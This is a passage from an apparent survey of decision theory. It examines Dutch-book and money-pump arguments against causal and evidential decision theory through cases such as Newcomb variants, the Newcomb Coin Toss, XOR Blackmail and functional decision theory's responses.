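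Mennen also considered an agent who is uncertain of its choice only because it expects to learn something before it acts. By the time it chooses, its causal values may have changed, but the contract still refers to the old ones, so the agent might have a reason to keep it. If the contract referred to the new values instead, the agent would not buy it, because it would see that the contract could pay only if *a* later looked inferior and the agent performed *a* anyway.

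This is a gap in the general recipe, but it does not help the buyer of the boxes. No matter how his confidence shifts between B1 and B2, the better box has a causal value of at least 50 cents, or 60 with the bookie's 10 cents. Keeping the contract and buying B1 is worth exactly 50 cents, so he still sells the contract.

### Betting on one's own choice

The recipe also assumes that the side bets do not change how likely the agent is to perform the act. One commenter objected that the agent should use the probability of performing the act given that it buys the contract. Buying the contract changes what the act is worth, which may change whether the agent performs it. On this view, the recipe only limits how far causal and evidential expectations can differ.

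Demski replied that the bookie can shrink the bets, for instance by multiplying all the payments by 0.001, until they are too small to change which act the agent chooses. This works unless two acts are exactly tied. He also pointed out that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, that betting on an event doesn't change how likely it is, even though people can bet on elections in which they vote.

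Alex Appel raised a case where the bets do seem to matter. An agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had disturbed its workings, in which case it would lose another 1,000. Going right therefore has an evidential value of −1,010 but a causal value of −10. To profit from the difference, a bookie might offer a bonus for going right. But if the bonus is large enough to make the right path attractive, going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski again replied that the bets could be tiny. Going right would then still be evidence of a cosmic ray, but it would also still be a malfunction rather than a choice, so Mennen's objection still applies.

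The agent also has to value the contract by conditional probabilities beforehand and by causal ones while choosing. Demski argues that rational agents normally bet according to their beliefs, so an agent that doesn't see a bet as a way of influencing the outcome uses its ordinary conditional beliefs. When the sale is part of the choice, CDT evaluates it together with the act. One commenter objected that CDT guides decisions, not beliefs, so the agent never believes that the contract is worthless. But the bookie only needs the agent to sell, which CDT recommends whatever the agent believes.

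A critic might say that by the time the agent sells, it has learned which act it is performing. Demski denies this, because an agent can consider an act without knowing that it will perform it. He adds that new information could not justify the loss anyway. People often buy a bet and sensibly sell it after learning more, but this agent sells no matter what it learns.

### Agreement without adopting EDT

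Demski concludes that causal expectations should equal evidential ones for any act the agent might perform. In his 2018 post, before he had a Dutch book to support this idea, he defended it by arguing that an agent should not hold expectations about its acts that experience keeps correcting in the same way.

Demski's example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move first, so the agent always gets 0. But a causal decision theorist who expects each move to lose if chosen and win if not chosen ends up valuing both moves at 1/2. If it could leave the game with a sure payoff of 1/4, it would keep playing and get 0 each time.

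Demski also notes a limit, which is that experience cannot correct expectations about an act the agent never performs. Two agents could therefore satisfy Demski's condition and still make different choices, each correctly predicting the result of its own. Demski has a partial answer for agents that plan far ahead. If an act's causal and evidential values differ greatly, such an agent has a reason to try the act and find out which value is right, unless it fears lasting harm.

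Demski does not think this favours EDT. His argument requires positive probabilities, and an agent with separate causal expectations can still evaluate an act when conditional probabilities are undefined. He also relies on Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. An agent that conditions directly on crossing can reason itself into believing that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it never crosses. Demski thinks an agent can avoid this by keeping causal expectations as a separate step, even if they always match the conditional ones.

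Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by asking what would happen if the agent performed them, whether or not the connection between act and outcome is physical. This includes timeless decision theory, which treats a choice and an accurate forecast of it as results of the same computation. Timeless decision theory usually favours one-boxing, but it must also meet his condition. If the predictor knows no more than the agent about what the agent will do, Demski thinks the choice gives the agent no new evidence and that EDT favours two-boxing. Timeless decision theory must then also favour two-boxing or face the buy-back bet, a result he calls unfortunate.

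An orthodox causal theorist would find the condition hard to accept because it would require the undecided buyer to value B1 at −$0.25, although his choice has no effect on its contents. One could instead try to bring the evidential expectations into line with the causal ones. Schwarz mentions philosophers who think that agents should regard the acts they are deliberating about as evidentially independent of the past, in which case EDT would also recommend two-boxing. But this would not stop the bookie, who sells the contract before deliberation begins, when the buyer still treats his choice as evidence.

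### Towards a general theorem

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski asked for a formal version of the argument, with exact assumptions and an account of when it fails. One commenter responded with a game that needs no predictor. Each member of a large group of causal decision theorists chooses "Sensible", which pays $1, or "Exceptional", which pays nothing. Everyone who chose with the majority then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2. If the players estimate the majority's choice in the same way, they will all choose alike and lose at least $1 each. The commenter expected the profits to disappear once the players had learned enough to divide about evenly.

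Sjölander's framework could help with a theorem, since it expresses both expectations in one notation. He uses it for a different test, which compares theories by how well a population would do if everyone had to follow them.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a new Dutch book based on the Sleeping Beauty problem and combines it with one that Hitchcock published in 2004 to argue against CDT. The article attributes the losses to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. The same explanation applies to the two boxes. If the seller predicted perfectly, nobody could buy B1 and find $3 in it. Yet a buyer who thought he was equally likely to choose either box would still give B1 a causal value of 50 cents, because he would see a 50% chance that he buys B2 and leaves $3 behind in B1.

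## Paying to avoid evidence: Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss

Most of the schemes described so far take money from causal decision theorists. Evidential decision theorists are vulnerable in a different way, because they will sometimes pay not to learn something. Wells illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem he calls Viewcomb, in which the agent can either look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or both.

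An evidential decision theorist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the million is there, her choice can no longer be evidence about it, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. She can foresee this before she looks, and she knows that taking both boxes is a sign that the predictor left the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, her options are worth:

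Look, then take both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Pay, then take one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 − fee = $900,000 − fee

The evidential decision theorist will therefore pay up to $799,000 to stay ignorant. She prefers one-boxing in the original problem by the same amount, because for her, looking amounts to deciding to take both boxes. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway, so he looks and pays nothing.

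The calculation assumes that EDT favours two-boxing once the agent can see the contents. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the usual reason, that a decision provides no information about something the agent already knows. However, *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) presents a formal model in which EDT still recommends one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary formula, under which an agent who has seen the million assigns it a probability of 1 whichever act she chooses.

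The ordinary formula fails if the predictor never makes a mistake. Taking both boxes then has probability zero when the million is there, and EDT doesn't define a value for an act with probability zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids this in its model of Newcomb's problem by giving the predictor a small chance of error.

### The value of free evidence

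In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before making a decision. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, gives a simple example of why this seems right. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $100, and the agent is 75 per cent confident that it is A. Taking A straight away is worth $75. If she looks inside A first, she will know where the money is and can take that box, so looking first is worth $100.

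To value a look in advance, an agent works out the best act for each thing she might see. She then averages the values of those acts, weighted by how likely she is to see each thing. With *E* for what she sees, the causal and evidential formulas are:

U(look) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × (causal value of the best act, given Eₖ)

V(look) = Σₖ P(Eₖ | look) × (evidential value of the best act, given Eₖ)

An agent who has looked can still do what she would have done without looking, and sometimes she will find that another act is better. The average value of choosing the best act after looking therefore cannot be lower than the average value of any single act, provided that both averages use the same probabilities for what she might see. The causal formula uses the same probabilities for both, but the evidential formula may use different ones, because looking and acting without looking can be evidence for different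 things. In Viewcomb, the probability of the million is 0.1 given that the agent looks and 0.9 given that she takes one box without looking.

An evidentialist can reply that Good's theorem is less secure than it seems. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" as stated. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this. Looking is a way to do this in the example of A and B, where the agent takes whichever box holds the money, but not in Viewcomb, where the evidentialist takes both boxes whatever she sees. This explains why looking does her no good, but it explains less well why she should pay a fortune to avoid it, since a causalist also acts the same way whatever he sees, and to him the look is merely useless.

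*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing rules for how they should choose. So a causal theorist who avoids the Adversarial Offer by holding a set of probabilities is poorly placed to object to EDT because of Viewcomb.

Wells also argues that EDT sometimes allows an agent to do something now that is certain to make a preferred option rational later, which he suggests nobody can rationally do. A student who doesn't want to study for a test, for instance, might look for evidence that studying makes no difference, but he cannot be sure of finding it. In Viewcomb, looking is certain to make two-boxing rational, but EDT tells the agent not to look, so this objection doesn't apply there.

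### Richer in spite of the fee

Wells does not count Viewcomb against EDT, because evidentialists end up richer than causalists in it. If the fee is small, evidentialists average nearly $900,000, while causalists average $101,000.

Someone who looked and then took only the opaque box, whatever it contained, would do even better, averaging $900,000 without paying a fee. Wells calls her an insane theorist because she would sometimes take a box she could see was empty and leave $1,000 behind. In his view, she is rich because the predictor rewards people like her in advance.

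Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) explores judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. According to the review of *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this approach favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, if it is applied to people's dispositions to choose. Greene nevertheless denies that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb problems vindicate EDT, because their success does not carry over to other problems.

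### A coin, a light and a fee

To criticise EDT, Wells needed a problem in which the predictor has no control over the prizes. In the Newcomb Coin Toss, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, and can either have it for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gets her nothing extra.

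| | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Buy the box | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

After the distributor fills the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it and turns a light on or off. In two of the four possible cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to decide whether the light is on.

| | Forecast: buy | Forecast: take for free |
|---|---|---|
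| Cheque | Coin toss | On |
| Invoice | Off | Coin toss |

Before deciding about the box, the agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look.

Suppose that she believes the predictor is perfect. If she looks and the light is on, buying the box tells her that the predictor expected her to buy it. The light can be on in that case only if the box contains the cheque, so buying is worth a certain $3,000. Taking the box for free tells her that the predictor expected that. The light is then always on with a cheque and on half the time with an invoice, so the cheque has a probability of 2/3:

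Light on, buy: $3,000

Light on, take for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

If the light is off, taking the box for free means that it certainly contains the invoice. If she buys it, the cheque has a probability of 1/3:

Light off, buy: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667

Light off, take for free: −$4,000

Under EDT, buying is about $333 better whether the light is on or off. Yet before she looks, she hopes that she will not buy. Her choice on its own is no evidence about the first coin, so the probability of the cheque is 0.5 whether or not she buys. Buying is then worth −$2,000 on average, and taking the box for free is worth $1,000.

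These verdicts are consistent because buyers and non-buyers tend to see the light in different states. The light is on for only a quarter of buyers, but for three-quarters of people who take the box for free. A buyer does slightly better than a non-buyer who sees the light in the same state, but she is much more likely to find it off, which is the bad result. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

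The evidentialist foresees that if she looks, she will buy. If she pays the fee instead, she learns nothing and takes the box for free:

Look, then buy: 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

Pay the fee, then take for free: 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000

She therefore pays the fee and loses an average of $1,000 a game. A causal decision theorist looks at the light and takes the box for free, since this leaves him $3,000 better off whatever the box contains. He gains an average of $1,000 a game.

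In an appendix, Wells repeats the calculation for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. He calculates values of $2,900 for buying and $2,700 for taking the box for free when the light is on, and −$3,700 and −$3,900 respectively when it is off. Without his rounding, the advantage of buying is about $224 in both cases. The averages of −$1,000 and +$1,000 stay the same, because they depend only on the first coin.

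With these prizes, the predictor must be right at least about 97 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the evidentialist would take the box for free after looking and would have no reason to pay the fee. A lower purchase price would allow for a less reliable predictor. If buying the box cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, a predictor who was right 90 per cent of the time would be good enough. The evidentialist will pay any fee below the purchase price, because she expects looking to cost her that much.

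### Paying for a free box

The result resembles a money pump, since the evidentialist ends up with the same box as the causalist but is $2,000 poorer. She could have looked at the light and then taken the box for free, which would have left her $2,000 better off whether it contained the cheque or the invoice. A person who supplied the boxes and collected the fees would gain an average of $1,000 from each evidentialist and lose an average of $1,000 to each causalist.

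The evidentialist loses only in expectation, because half the time she finds a cheque and finishes $4,000 ahead. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same expected loss, because both assign the cheque a probability of 0.5 before the game starts.

However, she loses money only because she has to play. If she could decline the game, she would, since she values it at −$1,000. The organiser could attract her by making both outcomes $2,000 better, with a cheque for $8,000 or an invoice for $2,000. She would then play, pay the fee and gain an average of $1,000, compared with $3,000 for a causalist. She would be gaining less than she could, whereas the Adversarial Offer takes money from buyers who could have declined it.

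Like the causal decision theorist who pays the opt-out fee, the evidential decision theorist pays to avoid a later choice that her own theory would recommend. Unlike him, she would learn something relevant between the two choices, because she would see a light. But she knows in advance that either light would lead her to buy, so her decision would not depend on which one she saw.

An evidentialist could blame the loss on her inability to bind herself. If she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells answers that causalists can't bind themselves either, and they still do better, so this inability does not explain the difference. He adopts Meacham's view that a lack of binding excuses a theory only if its rivals need binding too. He also finds it worrying that EDT would recommend that she make sure she follows CDT, if she could. That advice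 would make sense for someone who expected to become irrational, forget something or change her values, but the evidentialist expects none of these.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In 2012, Ahmed and Huw Price argued more formally that everyone can see one-boxers do better on average in Newcomb's problem, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

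Wells thinks the argument begs the question if it relies on the premise that a rational choice is the one with the highest expected return. An act's expected return is its evidential value, which causal theorists deny is the right guide to choice. He finds the argument more persuasive as an inference to the best explanation, which concludes that EDT gives good advice and CDT gives bad advice because that best explains why one-boxers are richer.

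He then offers a rival explanation, using a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes and nothing in it for everyone else. A transparent box contains $1,000. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, but because of their eye colour rather than their choice. Each of them gives up $1,000 by leaving the transparent box. Everyone should take both boxes, including an evidentialist who knows her own eye colour. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the kind of brain the predictor rewards.

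Wells therefore proposes an equal-opportunity condition, on which comparing agents' wealth shows who chooses well only if their circumstances don't differ systematically. By an agent's circumstances he means what each of her acts would bring about, which Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis. Newcomb's problem fails this condition because one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Wells holds that the Newcomb Coin Toss meets it, because a fair coin fixes the contents before the predictor does anything. He concludes that the best explanation of the evidentialists' poverty is that EDT gives bad advice. Lewis had looked for a case that would turn the taunt against evidentialists and concluded that none existed. Frank Arntzenius later proposed one based on baseball bets, but Wells considers it unsound.

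Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the causalists' reply to the usual argument. He calls this reply the opportunity defence, because it says that two-boxers who made $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of her own accord, while someone else stands ready to make her do it if she shows signs of choosing otherwise. Philosophers who use these cases typically say she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot use the opportunity defence. His argument only affects causalists who accept that reading of Frankfurt cases. It also doesn't affect the Newcomb Coin Toss, where Wells relies on everyone having the same chance of a cheque.

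### Ahmed's reply and Weatherson's rejoinder

Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (*Mind*, 2020). He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists and end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example could give rise to four different decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He adds that evidentialists typically also have better opportunities, so he does not present their success as proof that they choose better. He also claims that in another case causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up worse off.

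As Weatherson explains, Ahmed considers the comparison unfair because the evidentialist and the causalist have different evidence at the first stage about a later event that matters to their present choice. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT later, and the causalist knows that he will follow CDT. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would also pay the fee.

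Wells's own definition of circumstances gives this complaint some support. If the evidentialist refuses the fee, she will end up with $3,000 or −$7,000, because she will buy the box. If the causalist refuses it, he will end up with $6,000 or −$4,000. Refusing the fee would therefore have different results for each of them, although the coin works the same way for both. Comparing them at the second stage does not help Wells either, because evidentialists who have looked do better on average than causalists who see the same light.

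But the first-stage difference exists only because the evidentialist, following her theory, would make a pointless purchase. If that excuses her, the causal decision theorist who pays to opt out of the Adversarial Offer has the same excuse.

The complaint is also hard to combine with Ahmed's use of Newcomb Insurance against CDT. There he objected that a different sequence of choices would have paid causalists more, and excused evidentialists because their choices were evidence about the forecast. Evidentialists don't have that excuse in the Newcomb Coin Toss. Looking and taking the box for free pays $2,000 more than paying the fee and taking it, whatever is inside, and neither sequence is evidence about the contents. An evidentialist could borrow Schwarz's reply that an agent controls only one choice at a time, but she would then have to let causalists use it in Newcomb Insurance.

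Weatherson replies that Ahmed's complaint would also defeat the usual argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist thinks his opaque box is empty, while the evidentialist thinks hers is full. Their beliefs differ because each knows how he or she will choose. If such differences make it unfair to compare their wealth, then it is also unfair to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich.

The rejoinder does not show that EDT is wrong, and Weatherson does not claim that it does. He wants to discredit arguments from average wealth in general, and has devised a game in which evidentialists do worse than some causalists even though both groups have the same expectations about themselves. An evidentialist could accept his point, drop the taunt about Newcomb's problem and still object to CDT's losses in cases where the opportunities are equal. Spencer and Wells's Frustrater is close to such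 a case, since the prizes add up to the same sum whoever is choosing.

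## Choosing what the evidential agent hears: Yankees v. Red Sox and XOR Blackmail

If an evidential decision theorist will pay to avoid evidence, someone who controls what she hears may be able to exploit her. In two well-known cases, a predictor sends the agent a true message whose content depends partly on what she is about to do. Under EDT, she should then choose the act that makes the message good news, even if the act changes nothing she cares about. David Lewis had this kind of behaviour in mind when he accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news.

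### Backing the Red Sox

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagined a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. Before each game, the agent must place one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

With no further information, both theories favour betting on the Yankees. That bet is worth 70 cents on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −70 cents. But before the agent bets, a perfect predictor of the games and her choices tells her whether she will win or lose.

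If an evidentialist hears that she will win, she expects $1 from backing the Yankees and $2 from backing the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore backs the Red Sox after either message, and they win only one game in ten:

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist backs the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game. This assumes that he has no opinion about which bet he will place, so he learns nothing about which team will win from hearing that he will win his bet.

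Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In particular, new evidence should not shift her preferences in a direction she can predict. He compares a person's future self to a friend who shares all her beliefs and desires, has learned something more, and can only give advice. It would be odd to ignore such a friend. Yet before the message, the evidentialist values a bet on the Yankees $1.40 above one on the Red Sox, and she knows that after the message she will value the Red Sox bet $1 above the Yankees bet.

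A ticket seller could exploit this change if the agent didn't look ahead. Suppose she starts with a Red Sox ticket. She would pay $1 to exchange it for a Yankees ticket before the message and 90 cents to change it back afterwards. She would end up with her original ticket and $1.90 less. Arntzenius gives a similar example about switching an order between orange juice and coffee. He accepts that someone who foresees the second switch may sensibly refuse the first, but he still finds the foreseeable change of preference worrying.

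### Before and after the message

In their reply, *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), Ahmed and Price call the example "subtly incoherent". Wells agrees that the argument fails and explains that it mixes two points of view. Before the message, the evidentialist expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox. EDT advises her to back them only after the message, when she expects to do better that way. Among people told they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and the others get $1. Among people told they will lose, those who back the Red Sox lose $1 and the others lose $2.

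This shows that she never places a bet she expects at the time to be the worse one, but she still loses about $700 over 1,000 games. As with the light in the Newcomb Coin Toss, she does better than other people who get the same message, but she gets the bad message far more often.

Wells's own criticism concerns the causalist. Suppose the causalist expects to back the Yankees and hears that he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will probably win, so they are the better bet. Backing the Yankees has the higher causal value only if he gives them more than a 2/3 chance of winning. Given that he will lose, the Yankees win only if he backs the Red Sox, so he would have to think he is less than 1/3 likely to back the Yankees. A causalist who knows how he makes decisions cannot believe this and also expect to back them, so his choice is unstable, as in Death in Damascus.

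The causal agent also has a problem if he hears that he will win. Backing either team is then stable, because he will expect whichever team he settles on to win. Like EDT, Schwarz's best-equilibrium CDT would then choose the Red Sox bet, which pays $2.

The predictor may also be unable to keep her promise. Suppose a man would bet on the Yankees if he heard that he would win and on the Red Sox if he heard that he would lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, neither message would be true. The set-up works reliably only for people who place the same bet whatever they hear, and a causalist who knows his own habits may not do that.

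Wells tries to repair the argument by letting the agent pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. The evidentialist pays, and would pay up to $1.40 a game. But the causalist also pays, because he can't otherwise count on himself to bet on the Yankees, and he ends up no richer than she does. In the Newcomb Coin Toss, a causalist takes the box for free whatever he believes about himself, so Wells thinks his own case succeeds and this one fails.

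### A letter about termites

XOR Blackmail, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, avoids this difficulty because CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent believes about himself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that asks for it. The predictor sends the letter, which explains this rule, only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means exactly one of two.)

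Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that the chance of termites is 1 in 100. The homeowner's losses are then:

| | Termites (1 in 100) | No termites (99 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay if asked | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse if asked | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An evidentialist who has received the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and would pay any demand below $1,000,000.

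The average cost of each policy is:

Pay if asked: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse if asked: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying costs $990 more on average and prevents no damage, since the house is just as likely to have termites either way.

An evidentialist will pay even if the predictor is imperfect. If the forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, an evidentialist who has received the letter puts the chance of termites at about 8.3 per cent if she refuses and 0.1 per cent if she pays. Her expected cost is then about $83,000 if she refuses and about $2,100 if she pays. With these sums, she would pay even if the forecasts were right only 52 per cent of the time.

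Eells's defence of EDT, which relies on the agent's self-knowledge, doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly and is sure she will pay. They conclude that requiring her choice to be ratifiable would not help either, but this is wrong on the causal definition of ratifiability. Even if she is sure she will pay, refusing would make her $1,000 better off, so paying is not ratifiable. But an evidentialist who accepted only ratifiable acts would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which most evidentialists want to avoid.

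### What kind of loss is this?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT makes its followers "systematically exploitable", because anyone who can predict an evidentialist can take money from her this way. Her expected loss is $990, a figure on which CDT and EDT agree before the letter arrives. The loss is not certain, because one time in 100 the house has termites and the blackmailer gets nothing. Paying is a bad policy whatever the probability of termites, because it costs her $1,000 more than refusing if there are none and makes no difference if there are some.

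Once the letter comes, paying is worth $999,000 more to her than refusing. She can say, in the spirit of Ahmed and Price's reply, that homeowners who get the letter and pay do far better than those who get it and refuse. This comparison is misleading because the rule for sending letters selects payers without termites and refusers with them. Among all homeowners, 1 in 100 payers and 1 in 100 refusers have termites, so a comparison made before the letters go out meets Wells's equal-opportunity condition, and in that comparison the payers are poorer.

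Someone else could turn the evidentialist's expected loss into a sure one, as the opt-out fee does for the causalist. Suppose that before the predictor makes a forecast, a bank offers to block any payment to blackmailers for $900. The evidentialist expects to lose $990 without this protection, so she buys it. Whether or not she has termites, she is then $900 poorer than if she had declined the offer and ignored any letter. In her defence, she would learn something between choosing whether to buy protection and choosing whether to pay the blackmailer, unlike the causalist who pays to opt out.

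### Rigging the signal

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge against EDT, but they offer a case they consider stronger because it lacks the unusual predictor that a reader might blame for the result. A prisoner's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90 per cent likely to be green if the coin landed heads and 90 per cent likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

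If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, the light is weaker evidence, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light in the first. In one version, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that paying lowers the probability to about 87 per cent. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough.

Paying has no effect on the coin, and prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't. If he always pays when he sees red, he spends an average of $1.09 over the two rounds for nothing. Paying here is harder for an evidentialist to defend than paying to avoid evidence, because he has no later decision to protect. The case depends on how he should reason when he doesn't know what time it is, but Isaacs and Levinstein designed the 87 per cent version so that the answer is the same on all the major views of that question.

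### Theories that refuse to pay

Under CDT, the homeowner should not pay, because her payment cannot affect whether she has termites. Paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not she has them. The same dominance reasoning favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist refuses the blackmailer but also misses out on the million in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory under which an agent would refuse the blackmailer and still take one box. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but it would make no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed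 the same. So when an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, and she takes one.

Whether a house has termites doesn't depend on a prediction of what its owner would do, so when the FDT agent imagines paying the blackmailer, she keeps the probability of termites fixed and changes only the circumstances in which she gets a letter. With a 1 in 100 chance of termites, her average loss is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing, so she refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein cite FDT as evidence that one-boxing need not be a way of managing the news.

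Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same verdict by different reasoning. Like Meacham's committal decision theory, it tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before she received any evidence. Refusing is the cheaper policy by $990, so she refuses. Even an agent who ranked policies by evidential value would refuse, because before the letter comes, a policy of paying is not evidence about termites. EDT's trouble therefore comes from evaluating the payment after the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT also compares policies instead of single acts.

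These theories also resist some threats that work on both CDT and EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent would refuse, so an accurate blackmailer would not target that agent. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 per cent, FDT recommends paying.

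By the time causal and evidential decision theorists can choose here, the program is running and the least they can lose is $1,000. They are therefore not exploited in the way that the sender of the termite letter exploits the evidentialist. They lack a disposition that would have deterred the blackmailer, and both would pay for a way to commit themselves beforehand.

### Should a policy bind someone who already has the news?

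In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an ordinary blackmail case in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells the victim to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He thinks refusing would be insane, though he accepts that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

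The baseball bets raise the same problem. Always betting on the Yankees is the better policy, worth an average of 70 cents a game. But an agent who follows it will sometimes hear that she is going to lose, so she can infer that the Red Sox will win. She must still bet on the Yankees and lose $2, when a bet on the Red Sox would have won her $2.

In a case called Bomb, the agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box costs her $100. The predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to go right. FDT recommends going left, because if the agent's decision procedure had selected the left-hand box, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* maintains that going left is correct.

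Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. They add that agents who behave this way end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one compares. People who follow FDT face blackmail less often, but among people who do face it, causalists fare much better. He would rather build a causal decision theorist proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, which would also deter blackmailers.

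One defender of FDT replied that a person who has received a threat can't be sure she is real, because she might be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. In that case, her refusal would stop the blackmailer from making the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

FDT also has a technical problem. To evaluate an act that FDT rejects, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false supposition, so the agent could derive both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of this reasoning, and they rely on the agent being told which facts depend on her decision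 function.

None of this gives the evidentialist a reason to pay when the termite letter arrives. The objection to policies applies when refusing would leave the agent worse off in her actual situation, as in Mechanical Blackmail, where her payment stops the program. Here, refusing leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not the house has termites. CDT therefore recommends refusing, regardless of what she would have agreed to before the letter came.

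## Exploitation without a predictor: Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem

The example of the prisoner who pays to rig the light uses memory loss instead of a predictor. Philosophers had already used memory loss to build Dutch books against followers of both CDT and EDT. Most of these Dutch books start from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented in 2000.

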